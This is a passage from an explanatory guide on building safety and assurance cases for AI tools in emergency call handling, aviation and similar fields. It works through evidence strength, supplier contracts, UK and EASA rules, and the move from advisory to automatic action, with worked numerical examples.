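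With so many people involved, it can be hard to establish who was responsible. A front-line user can also become a "liability sink", taking the blame for an output they did not create and had no good way to check. The handler in the invented room is clearly at risk of this.

Ryan and colleagues find the usual project chart inadequate because it assigns only broad tasks, such as preparing the safety case. They draw diagrams that connect each person or organisation to particular decisions, actions and omissions. Even without a diagram, the control room could sign something better than a statement that the tool is "acceptably safe". It could record that the duty supervisor must tell handlers when the tool stops, and that the operations director accepted a risk of about 28 additional missed arrests a year in exchange for about 120 additional recognised ones.

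The record also matters in court. Ryan and colleagues expect lawyers to use a safety case after an accident to work out how the risk arose. They argue that where liability depends on fault, it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable if they had diligently assessed the risk and followed good practice. But engineers have not yet agreed what good practice is for trained models, so an operator needs to explain its reasons as well as list the standards it followed.

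### How much each kind of evidence can support

Evidence for a claim is strong if it would be unlikely to turn up were the claim false. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance cases, recommend weighing evidence on this principle in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). One simple measure is the likelihood ratio:

probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false

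In the invented room's shadow trial, the tool passes on accuracy if it flags at least 418 of 500 arrests. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about 83% of the time, and one that only matched the handlers' 80% would pass about 2.5% of the time. A pass is therefore about 33 times as likely at 85% as at 80%, so a manager who had thought the two sensitivities equally likely should be about 97% sure of the higher one after a pass.

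Now suppose that 95% of good tools and 80% of poor ones would pass an audit of how their developers worked. The ratio is about 1.2, so a pass raises the manager's confidence that the tool is good only from 50% to 54%. A supplier's advertised success may raise it even less, because the supplier would advertise its best result whether the tool was good or poor.

The ranking depends on the claim. For the claim that a service will make better decisions with a tool, the usual kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest as follows:

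| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's claims | What the tool is meant to do | Whether it does it |
| Process audit | The developers worked carefully | Whether the product works |
| Benchmark score | One product beats another on the same test | Accuracy on the operator's own cases |
| Local test | Accuracy on the operator's own cases | What staff do with the output |
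| Operating record | Reliability in service, and some rare failures | What would have happened without the tool |
| Trial with users | Whether decisions or outcomes improve | Very rare failures and later changes |

Formal proof does not fit into this order. A proof can show that a property holds for every possible input, for example that the tool can never send a command to the telephone system. This is stronger than any test, but it holds only if the proof's assumptions match the real equipment, and no proof can establish that a caller's description means cardiac arrest. Independent review doesn't fit either, because it produces little new data. It is useful because reviewers can find tests that do not support the claims attached to them.

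In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw on 112 studies to sort evidence into seven families: direct tests, comparisons with a baseline, risk models, expert judgement, formal verification, operating data, and analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. They propose checking whether each piece of evidence is independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and whether it covers the relevant conditions. The taxonomy helps reveal missing kinds of evidence, but it doesn't weigh one kind against another, and direct tests could include both an afternoon's testing and a large trial with users.

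Their review is most useful for the weaknesses it found. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was, or how much worse would be too much. They did not consistently state the quality of their evidence. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring and action after release.

Lee and colleagues, like the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, call for each claim to include the conditions under which it holds. In the hypothetical call room, the claim might be that the tool flags more than 80% of cardiac arrests on English-language calls with the current telephone system, software version and alert threshold.

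A comparison with earlier versions can easily mislead because, as with the ambulance tool's update, a better average can hide new failures. This problem applies to one of their examples, the argument that a new language model is safe because earlier versions were used safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks.

### The Copenhagen tool in Wales

The Welsh Ambulance Service covers about three million people and takes more than half a million calls a year. It wanted assurance before adopting the tool that Blomberg and colleagues had tested in Copenhagen, so it began a project called ASSIST to build a safety case, working with the tool's Danish maker, Corti, and researchers from York and elsewhere.

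Corti was already confident in its tool, stating in *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales* that research from Copenhagen had proven the tool's potential to reduce undetected cardiac arrests by more than 40%. The word "potential" matters, given the result of the Copenhagen trial.

In the study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned to use hazards to set safety requirements for the clinical service, then use those to set requirements for the model and its display. They would then test the tool in simulation, measuring how quickly staff recognised a cardiac arrest and acted, their workload, and their experience of using the tool. They also planned to interview 15 to 20 staff, asking among other things what would make them more or less confident in the tool's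 safety.

The Welsh case would have needed at least the following steps:

| Claim | Evidence from elsewhere | Gap in Wales |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recognises arrests | Studies of past calls in Denmark and Sweden | British English was still in testing, and few arrest calls are in Welsh |
| Call handlers do better with it | No significant gain in the Copenhagen trial | The trial did not explain why, and Welsh staff had not used the tool |
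| Earlier recognition helps patients | Studies in densely populated areas | Ambulances often have long rural journeys |

The language gap would have been hard to close. If the UK's 60,000 annual cardiac arrests outside hospital were spread evenly by population, Wales would have roughly 2,700. If one in 50 of the calls were in Welsh, there would be 54 a year. If the tool flagged 46 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 73% to 92%, so the service would need several years of recordings to tell a good result from a poor one.

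The project had difficulty getting any recordings. Patient confidentiality law lets health staff assume that patients consent to sharing information for their own care, but testing an algorithm did not appear to count as care. The project could not make the recordings fully anonymous, because a voice can identify someone even after the name and address are removed. Asking callers for consent would have reminded them of what may have been the worst moment of their lives.

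The team needed patient data to show that the tool was safe enough for patient care, but could not rely on the usual legal basis because the tool was not yet used in care. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had faced the same problem when it shared 1.6 million patient records with Google DeepMind to test an app for kidney disease. The trust argued that it could not have signed off the app as safe without real data. The health department's senior adviser on data protection replied that testing was not direct care.

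Informal talks with the data protection regulator produced a possible solution, in which the Welsh service would keep the recordings and Corti's engineers would run the software on the service's computers. Corti doubted that a separate local copy was feasible. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that the arrangement would shift the burden of safety assurance from the developer to the ambulance service. Neither had done this kind of work before.

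The Health Research Authority's *ASSIST* entry gives a planned duration of 11 months and 10 days. Negotiations over data took more than 18 months of a two-year project. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* page says that work on the safety case had started but testing was still to come, and it lists no finished case. An operator planning a similar project should agree access to data before setting a date for going live, and preferably before buying anything.

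Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects from the York programme that funded ASSIST. Sujan also led ASSIST, so this is partly a review of his own work, but ASSIST was the only one of the 22 to have used a method for studying the whole system of work, including people, tasks, equipment and organisation.

York's more recent framework is meant to make this wider view routine. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call for an argument that is balanced (weighing safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting the social, ethical and technical parts) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice, such as matching effort to risk).

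In Wales, the technical part would cover whether the model recognises cardiac arrests, and the system part whether call handlers and crews then help patients sooner. The ethical part would cover whether Welsh speakers get a worse service and whether the benefit justifies using distressing recordings. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on the framework for general-purpose models in safety-critical settings. The framework is a sensible way to organise a case, but it cannot make up for missing recordings.

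### When the supplier withholds data or changes the model

An operator that buys a tool may never see the data behind it, but can still test the tool on its own cases and claim only what those tests support. Without the data, it will find it harder to explain an odd failure or predict who else might be affected. If the supplier will not share the data because it is confidential, an independent assessor could examine it under a confidentiality agreement and answer a few agreed questions, such as how many of the recorded arrests involved children.

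The operator has most bargaining power before it signs. Besides notice of updates and a way back to the old version, it should ask for:

- test results for the exact version on sale, including the failures and the groups of people tested
- the right to test the tool and show the results to regulators, insurers and independent reviewers
- prompt reports of faults and incidents at other customers' sites
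- stored inputs and outputs, labelled with the version that produced them
- the supplier's help with investigations, even after the contract ends

A small service may not get all of this. It can still check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 recorded calls through the tool every night. If the tool normally gives identical outputs for identical calls, any difference suggests a change. A language model's outputs may vary from night to night, so the service would have to look for a larger shift than usual.

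UK defence asks for evidence in a standard form. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the Defence AI Centre's handbook includes templates for model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. It adds system cards because a model card contains little information about the equipment, people and surroundings the model will work with. Cards make gaps easier to spot, but a supplier's card is an unverified claim until somebody checks its main figures against the test records.

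UK defence's Model Arena is meant to let buyers compare different suppliers' models on the same tests, which should help them draw up a shortlist. The model that scores best could still do badly with a particular unit's sensors, so the unit would have to test it again.

Third-party assurance can mean anything from repeating the tests to reading the supplier's documents. Before relying on a certificate, an operator should find out which version of the system the assessor examined and for what use, who chose the test data, and who paid. The supplier often pays. The assessment can still have value in that case, but the operator should ask whether the assessor has ever failed a system.

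### What UK health bodies are now told to check

England already has safety standards for health organisations introducing health IT (DCB0160) and for manufacturers (DCB0129), and both require a clinical safety case. The National Commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, would require more of everyone involved.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives the most practical detail for hospitals and ambulance services. The Commission wants contracts to state which risk controls and regulatory commitments each side is responsible for, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden after release. It also wants health departments to develop an "AI readiness toolbox" that organisations would use to check whether they have the necessary controls and governance for a particular product. Organisations that share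 their own methods would get access to others' work in return.

The report also shows why a product's registration should not be taken as proof of safety. Many suppliers of AI software declare it Class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device, and the Commission found that this left regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. Some of these products may need oversight beyond self-registration. For now, a buyer should ask who assigned the class and whether anyone outside the supplier has examined the evidence.

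The Commission proposes authorising new models in stages, an approach the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A model would start under close supervision, in organisations that could show they were ready for it, and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. Monitoring would continue throughout its working life. The public could look up safety information about a device, including incidents, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers. The Commission also wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors. England's health safety investigators welcomed this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026).

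The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Accepting them does not put them into force, and health services will need people to carry them out. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, which is the Commission's research partner, called this "the real test". If only large teaching hospitals can show they are ready, the early evidence will come from them, and smaller hospitals will have the same problem with it that Wales had with evidence from Copenhagen.

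### When the decision comes before the case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly and still supported signing it off.

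Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

AI teams face the same temptation, especially once their organisation has announced a launch date. Sujan and colleagues say a clinical safety case should communicate why a technology is acceptably safe, which presupposes that it is. They also offer a more modest aim, to make the risks explicit, which allows for the conclusion that the technology is not safe enough. Haddon-Cave similarly wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short enough for people to use.

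Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. The team records each one, then either answers it with evidence or states it as a remaining doubt. The case is ready when no credible remaining doubt would change the decision.

In the invented room, one such doubt is that some arrests never entered the test, because the handler missed them and sent no ambulance. Suppose 20,000 calls a year end without an ambulance, and reviewers check 600 of them and find no arrests. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 100 hidden arrests a year. If there were 100, handlers would be recognising 76% of all arrests, not 80%, and nobody would know how many of the 100 the tool could catch. Checking 3,000 calls without finding an arrest would reduce the upper limit to 20 a year. Staff could do this or record the doubt,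 but they should not just write "labels verified".

A written counter-argument can also help. Before the decision, someone outside the project uses the same evidence to write the best case for refusing the tool, and the manager reads it alongside the case for adoption. The outsider should have access to the raw results, because a summary may leave out those that count against the tool.

Independent reviewers need enough time to read the case, enough expertise to challenge it and no stake in the launch. They also need to report to someone who can stop the launch. The Nimrod's adviser was formally independent, but that did not protect the crew. There is little experimental evidence that any of these remedies improves decisions, but they cost little compared with the testing they protect.

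### Go-live checklist

This checklist is for a tool that only advises. Each answer should point to a document or a named person. If an answer is "no", the options are to wait, restrict the use, or record who accepts the gap and why.

1. **Use.** Does one page state what the tool does, what the user decides, and when staff should not rely on it?
2. **Refusals.** Has everyone who can refuse the tool, such as a regulator, an insurer or a network security team, seen the evidence they need?
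3. **Accuracy.** Has someone tested this exact version and alert threshold on the operator's own cases, using data its developers never saw?
4. **Weak spots.** Do the results show false alerts, margins of error and the groups for which evidence is thin?
5. **People.** Has a test with ordinary staff measured how they respond to correct output, wrong output and none at all?
6. **Live data.** Did the tool pass a shadow trial on criteria that the team fixed beforehand?
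7. **Disagreement.** Can users reject the output as easily as they accept it, without fear of blame?
8. **Residual risk.** Has a named manager accepted, in writing and in numbers, the harm that will remain, including harm to people who would have been better off without the tool?
9. **Supplier.** Does the contract provide notice of changes, time to test them, a way back and reports of incidents elsewhere?
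10. **Monitoring.** Does every warning limit have an action and a person to take it?
11. **Withdrawal.** Can staff switch the tool off at three in the morning, and could the service cope until the day shift arrives?
12. **Doubts.** Has an independent reviewer read the case, the list of unresolved doubts and the best argument for refusal?
13. **Honesty.** Can the manager name a result that would have stopped the launch?

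## From advice to automatic action: how the requirements change

Once staff have used an advisory tool for a year without trouble, someone will suggest letting it act without waiting for them. The software may not change, but much of the assurance case will no longer apply, because it covered a person and the tool working together. The operator has to work out which evidence still counts and what new evidence it needs.

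### What each role requires

| | Advisory role | Autonomous role |
|---|---|---|
| Target error rate | Low enough that staff do better with the tool than without it | Low enough to accept every error the tool makes, with a separate target for each action |
| Range of conditions | Ordinary conditions, with warnings to staff about weak spots | Every condition in which the tool can act, including rare ones, and a way to detect the rest |
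| Evidence about people | Tests of how users respond to correct output, wrong output and silence | Tests of anyone who supervises, takes over or deals with the results |
| Handling of failure | Staff notice and carry on without the tool | The system detects the failure and moves to a safe state |
| Monitoring | Accuracy, overrides and users' own skill | Accuracy, plus checks before each action takes effect |
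| Explanation | In time for the user to check the advice | Mainly afterwards, from complete records |
| Responsibility | Shared with a user who can really disagree | The operator, through the manager who granted the authority |

While the hypothetical ambulance tool only advises, its benefit depends on what handlers do when it alerts them and when it doesn't, so the operator needs trials with them. If the tool sends ambulances itself, handlers' responses to alerts matter much less, because every alert leads to an ambulance anyway. The operator then needs less evidence about users, but it still has to test anyone who is expected to step in.

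Rare cases need much more attention when the tool acts automatically. Suppose a first-aid class practising on a dummy accidentally rings the control room. A handler would sort this out with one question, but the tool would detect people counting compressions and might send an ambulance. A year of recordings may contain no such call, so testers have to imagine unusual cases and stage them. They will miss some, so the system also needs a way to limit the damage those cases cause.

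Setting the target is difficult. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a guidance notice for military aircraft and air traffic equipment, covers AI that replaces existing software or human decisions. It suggests that if the existing performance targets are acceptable, developers may be able to argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent". The invented tool would pass a simple version of that comparison, because it recognises 1,700 arrests a year and unaided handlers recognise 1,600. But if handlers already use the tool as an adviser, the fair comparison is with handlers and tool together, who recognise 1,692 in the good scenario. The difference of eight arrests a year is too small for any practical trial to detect.

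*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each increase in a business software agent's autonomy. This is sensible, but the paper presents it as a design requirement and leaves both numbers to engineers. An operator still has to derive them from the harm each action could do.

Explanation also serves a different purpose when a tool acts alone. EASA wants users to receive explanations in time to help them judge whether a decision is appropriate, and it wants systems to record enough data to explain their behaviour afterwards. With no user to judge the decision first, the recorded data become the main way to find out why the tool made an error, such as sending a crew to the wrong house.

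Responsibility is the least settled item in the table. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA considered that accountability would stay the same at Levels 1 and 2, where a person keeps oversight, but that Level 3, where the system has full authority, would need separate thought. By September 2026, EASA was still listing "who remains responsible" under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask applicants. An operator can't wait for a general answer, but it can name the manager who granted the authority and record the error rate that manager accepted.

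### How EASA scales its demands

EASA's 2024 paper lists its requirements as objectives and adjusts them on two scales. The first is the level of automation. Some objectives apply to every system from Level 1A upwards, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. EASA expects its work on Level 3 to add more.

The other scale is criticality, which EASA expresses as an assurance level. The level determines whether an applicant must satisfy an objective, must satisfy it with independent checking, or may decide for itself whether to satisfy it. Level A applies to aircraft components whose failure could be catastrophic, and lower levels apply as the possible consequences become less serious.

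For now, EASA's paper excludes models trained on labelled examples from the two highest aircraft levels, A and B, and from the two highest software levels in air traffic management. It accepts unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at a low level, D for aircraft. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and no agreed way yet to show that a highly critical system meets several of the hardest objectives.

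Testing alone could not fill that gap. The usual target for catastrophic failures in large airliners is less than one in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure. For conventional software, regulators make up for the missing flight hours by relying heavily on how carefully engineers wrote the software and checked it against precise requirements. A trained model has no complete set of such requirements, so this evidence is weak as well.

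The restriction may last some time. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, help the industry prepare for Levels 1 and 2 but do not yet offer a route to approval for Level 3. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and stops safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and release the new version through a controlled change process, so that the version in service has been tested.

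Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects approvals at 3B in 2050. EASA's own remarks in the article include no dates, and forecasts that far ahead are a poor basis for planning.

The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, is more open to automation. EASA extended it to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. According to the blogger mefby, the paper also introduces a "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The 2024 paper ruled out any reduction for items inside the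 AI part of a system.

There is a good argument for this change. Certifiers have traditionally examined what happens when a component breaks and given no credit for the accidents a system prevents, which can keep a useful system out of service. But net benefit is hard to measure. Most of the evidence will come from systems that people supervised, and may say little about how those systems perform unsupervised.

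### Granting authority one action at a time

Permission to act autonomously is too broad to approve or refuse as a whole. The ambulance tool could take several actions, and errors would be much more serious in some than in others.

Suppose the manager lets the tool send an ambulance whenever it raises an alert, but not withhold one, and handlers can still send ambulances as before. A patient in cardiac arrest then gets no ambulance only if the tool and the handler both miss the arrest, which happens 160 times a year in the invented room. The other 1,840 patients (92%) get an ambulance, compared with 1,600 when handlers work alone.

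Up to 5,940 dispatches a year would be needless, about 16 a day. That is roughly 25 for each of the 240 extra arrests, close to the 28 that researchers calculated from the Copenhagen trial. If each needless trip occupies a crew for half an hour, the trips take up about eight crew-hours a day, or one crew's shift. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else that crew would have done.

The figure of 1,840 is also a best case. If handlers came to trust the tool when it raised no alert, and so missed half of the 140 arrests that only they catch, the total would fall to 1,770. Callers also still need a handler to coach them through chest compressions, so automatic dispatch should prompt the handler to start asking questions. Otherwise, many of the extra 240 patients will wait for the crew without compressions.

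Now suppose the tool may also downgrade a call, so that no alert means no urgent response. It gives no alert on 192,360 calls a year, and 300 of these are arrests, so about one downgrade in 641 would be wrong. That rate is low partly because only one call in 100 is an arrest. If the room's target were one wrong downgrade in 10,000, the tool could miss no more than 19 arrests a year. That would require a sensitivity of about 99%, but the tool's is 85%.

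The room could allow downgrading only when the estimated probability of an arrest is extremely low. Suppose 100,000 calls, half of the year's total, fall below a second, much lower threshold, and eight of them turn out to be arrests. That rate, one in 12,500, is better than the target of one in 10,000. However, the count could easily be low by chance, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target would require no more than four arrests among those calls. Reviewers would also have to search for these arrests, because a downgraded patient may never see a crew that could record the mistake.

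A manager could therefore reach a different decision for each action:

| Invented example | Cost of an error | Can staff undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an alert | A few seconds of questions | Yes | The tool |
| Send an idle ambulance | A crew is unavailable for a while | Usually | The tool, after a trial and within limits |
| Divert a crew from another patient | The other patient waits longer | Hardly | The handler |
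| Downgrade a call | A patient in cardiac arrest may get no help in time | Only if someone notices | The handler |

The actions in the top half of the table add help, and those in the bottom half take it away. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't hold when the service is busy. If only one ambulance is free, sending it to a false alert leaves none for the next caller. The authority to send an ambulance should therefore depend on conditions, for instance that at least three other crews are free.

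The same approach works elsewhere. A power company might let a tool reroute electricity automatically but leave decisions to cut off customers to its engineers. In each case, the manager should sign off on a named action, under stated conditions, with its own error target.

### Why a good advisory record does not carry over

The tool's record as an advisory system can't replace much of the new testing, because it describes what handlers and the tool did together. Suppose the room has used the tool for three years and complaints about needless ambulances are rare. If handlers dismissed 95% of false alerts, they sent about 300 needless ambulances a year on its advice, fewer than one a day. With automatic dispatch, the same tool with the same accuracy could send 5,940 a year.

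Hard cases may also be missing from the record. A supervisor might have routed calls that needed an interpreter to a desk without the tool. If those calls account for a tenth of arrests, and the tool flags 60% of them and 85% of the rest, its sensitivity across all arrests is 82.5%, but the three-year record would show 85%. Once the tool acts by itself across the whole service, there may be nobody to route these calls elsewhere.

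Handlers also partly create the tool's input, because the model analyses the conversation they conduct with the caller. If a handler asks whether the patient's chest is moving, the caller's answer may push the probability over the threshold. If automatic dispatch led handlers to ask fewer questions, the model would have less information and could miss more arrests, even if the software stayed the same.

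A long record is still good evidence that the tool stays connected and that its alerts reach the right screen, and it may contain rare failures that no tester imagined. An operator that hopes to automate later can make the record far more useful by planning ahead. The system should log the action the tool would have taken before the handler acts. Reviewers then score that action against the crews' findings and count every mistake in full, even those a handler corrected. The room can also run the tool silently on the interpreter's desk, so that the record includes the hard calls.

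Even then, the log can't show how handlers and crews will adapt to automatic dispatch, or how callers will adapt when they hear that help is already coming. Testing this requires a limited live trial.

### What replaces the person

Handlers who check alerts reject absurd output, notice when the tool has stopped working, cope with calls unlike any before and prevent harmful actions. If the tool acts before a handler checks, the operator needs another way to do each of these jobs.

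The Military Aviation Authority's notice says that testing an AI component in every foreseeable condition is infeasible, as it already is for complex conventional software, and is no substitute for careful development. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), research for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that even a robust set of tests for a classifier can miss defects that lie between the test cases. For both documents, part of the answer is to design the whole system so that a mistake by the model does limited damage.

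The simplest protection is to put conventional limits around the model. The Military Aviation Authority suggests safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, to keep the overall behaviour within bounds. In the invented room, an ordinary program that engineers can check line by line could block automatic dispatch when few crews are free, when nobody has confirmed the address, or when the tool has already sent six ambulances in the past hour.

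The limit should be high enough that normal use rarely exceeds it and low enough to contain a fault, as the limit of six an hour is here. At the tool's usual 21 alerts a day, more than six in an hour would happen by chance about once every three years if calls were spread evenly through the day. If a fault made the tool flag every call, it would reach the limit in roughly a quarter of an hour, after sending out six crews instead of the whole fleet.

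A monitor works only if engineers can define danger without solving the same problem as the model. This is often possible in air traffic control, where a short program can calculate whether an instruction would bring two aircraft too close, however the AI arrived at it. In the ambulance room, the dangerous error is a missed cardiac arrest, and a program that could reliably recognise one would be a better version of the tool itself. Limits can therefore contain needless dispatches fairly well but do almost nothing about wrong downgrades, which is another reason to leave downgrading to handlers.

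Runtime checks are a second protection. EASA wants systems to monitor whether inputs are within the range and distribution covered by the evidence, whether outputs stay within set bounds, and whether the model's confidence is high enough. If a check fails, the system should not act on that output. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places runtime monitoring within a wider effort to assure systems whose behaviour nobody can fully characterise before release. It adds that models whose outputs vary by chance do not fit the pass-or-fail terms of traditional safety engineering.

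The ambulance tool could be set not to act when the line is poor or the caller speaks a language it hasn't been tested on. These checks will miss some unusual cases. The call from the first-aid class would probably pass them all, because the line is clear, the caller speaks English, and the model has learned to recognise the sound of compressions.

The remaining protection is a safe fallback. EASA uses the term "passivation" for taking the AI function out of action so that a conventional backup can take over. Its 2024 objectives on failure are written for systems with a user present. The system should diagnose the fault, alert the user, propose a solution and help to carry it out. Without a user, the system has to diagnose the fault and carry out the solution itself. It must also detect faults that a person would have noticed in passing, such as a screen that has not changed for an hour.

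Automatic dispatch has an easy fallback, because handlers can go back to sending ambulances as they did before. For downgrading, every call would have to keep its original priority by default, which is safe only if enough crews are available. Some systems have no simple safe state. The Military Aviation Authority mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible protections for uncrewed aircraft, but switching off an aircraft's controls in flight does not make it safe.

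Engineers also have to avoid counting a monitor as independent protection when it can fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 actions and the monitor misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 actions. But if one in ten of the model's mistakes comes from a faulty data feed that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, a dangerous action gets through about once in 9,200, nearly 11 times as often. EASA therefore says that applicants may need to show that protections are independent of the AI component.

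It also allows protections to compensate for a model that developers could not fully explain or verify, but not for a missing safety assessment, weak security or neglected ethical questions. This rule is sound because engineers who have not worked out how a system could do harm do not know what the monitor should prevent.

### Project Bluebird: an exam for an air traffic agent

Air traffic control is one of the few fields where researchers are testing AI for a whole operational job. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulation that uses operational data to reproduce real sectors and traffic. Researchers use it to train and test AI agents that give aircraft instructions.

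The project tests agents on exercises that trainee air traffic controllers also take, and expert instructors judge them. This is much better than a single accuracy score, because an agent can keep every pair of aircraft apart and still be a bad controller. For example, it might issue more instructions than pilots can follow, or leave the next sector with disordered traffic to sort out. Instructors notice such faults, and they can compare the agent with people whose performance they know well.

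As described earlier, one agent failed the exam because it struggled with long-term planning. A failure like this is informative because an agent that can't pass in a simulation, where conditions are if anything easier than in service, should not direct real aircraft.

A pass would be harder to interpret for an AI agent than for a human trainee. Examiners watch a trainee for a few hours and infer the rest, which is reasonable because they know how people generally behave. A trainee who handles a thunderstorm sensibly will probably also respond sensibly to a pilot who sounds confused, but an agent that handled the storm equally well might not. The exam would need to include many more unusual situations to support the same confidence in an agent. EASA has mentioned "licensing" AI agents as one possible way to reduce the remaining risk, and this difficulty would apply to any licence based on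 a human exam.

Simulation can supply far more practice than an exam because it can run many scenarios and repeat them. But more simulated hours do not help once the remaining risk lies in what the simulation leaves out. Suppose one real hour in 10,000 includes something the simulation does not reproduce, such as an unusual radio failure, and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in half of those hours. It would then make at least one dangerous mistake per 20,000 real hours on average, and even ten million simulated hours without a mistake would not reveal this.

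The project's planned trial with live flight data should narrow this gap, because real traffic contains combinations that nobody would think to script. The pilots responding to the agent would still be simulated, though, so the trial would not test how the agent handles any habits that real pilots have and simulated ones lack.

An agent that only advises controllers would need less evidence than one that issues instructions. The Military Aviation Authority expects virtual "co-controllers" to help people detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft, and it wants developers to agree their approach to assurance with the authority. An agent not approved to issue instructions might still be useful as a second check, provided it had been tested with controllers.

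### Releasing the person step by step

EASA's levels reflect what it says most of the industry plans to do: start with AI that assists people, move to teamwork between people and AI, and finally give the AI more autonomy. This approach is attractive because each stage produces evidence for the next, limits the harm if something goes wrong, and gives staff and the public time to get used to the system.

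The middle stages, where the system acts and a person watches, are the problem, because a system good enough to reach them rarely needs correcting. If the ambulance tool made one wrong decision in 10,000 calls, there would be 20 a year, and each of the 30 handlers would meet one about every 18 months. People don't stay alert for errors that rare, or keep the skill to respond to them. EASA warned in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and told authorities to ask whether the person's role was realistic in abnormal conditions.

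Some critics go further and argue that a nominal supervisor is worse than none, which can be true. Suppose the room wants at most one harmful error in 10,000 calls. Its managers assume that a supervisor will catch nine errors in ten, so they accept a tool that makes one in 1,000 calls. If the supervisor actually catches only two in ten, one error gets through in every 1,250 calls. If the managers had assumed no supervisor, they would have required a tool that met the target by itself, and patients would have suffered an eighth as many errors.

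In this example the supervisor still catches some errors, and the harm comes from the other safeguards that managers dropped because they believed someone was watching. If managers keep those safeguards, even a weak supervisor may help a little, unless that person also overturns many correct decisions, as reviewers did in some of the trials described earlier. An operator should therefore assume that a supervisor catches only the share of errors shown in a test, and none until a test has been done.

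Pilots' organisations oppose both full automation and the gradual removal of the person from decisions. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. In a position paper, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, and European pilots say AI should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also have a serious technical argument. The Cockpit Association points out that people can anticipate what is coming, whereas an AI system may stop responding at the edge of its operating domain or invent a solution without warning.

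Their rule suits decisions that leave time to compare options, but it would work badly for a collision warning. A list of options would have made the situation at Überlingen worse, and crews would have the same few seconds to act if an AI system did the job of TCAS.

The better way to reduce human involvement gradually is to hand over whole actions, rather than have someone pay less and less attention to all of them. The ambulance room might begin with automatic dispatch for English-language calls in daytime, when several crews are free. Handlers would still decide everything else, and they would have to keep listening so they could coach callers through chest compressions. If the results were good, the room could extend the hours or the types of call one at a time, reviewing the evidence each time. If an action leaves no time for a person to intervene, the room should skip the supervised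 stage. It should either prove that the tool and its safeguards are good enough on their own or leave the action to a handler.

Managers of the operations room should also decide, before the tool starts acting automatically, which results would end its authority to do so. Once they have given the freed staff other work, they will be reluctant to ask for those staff back.
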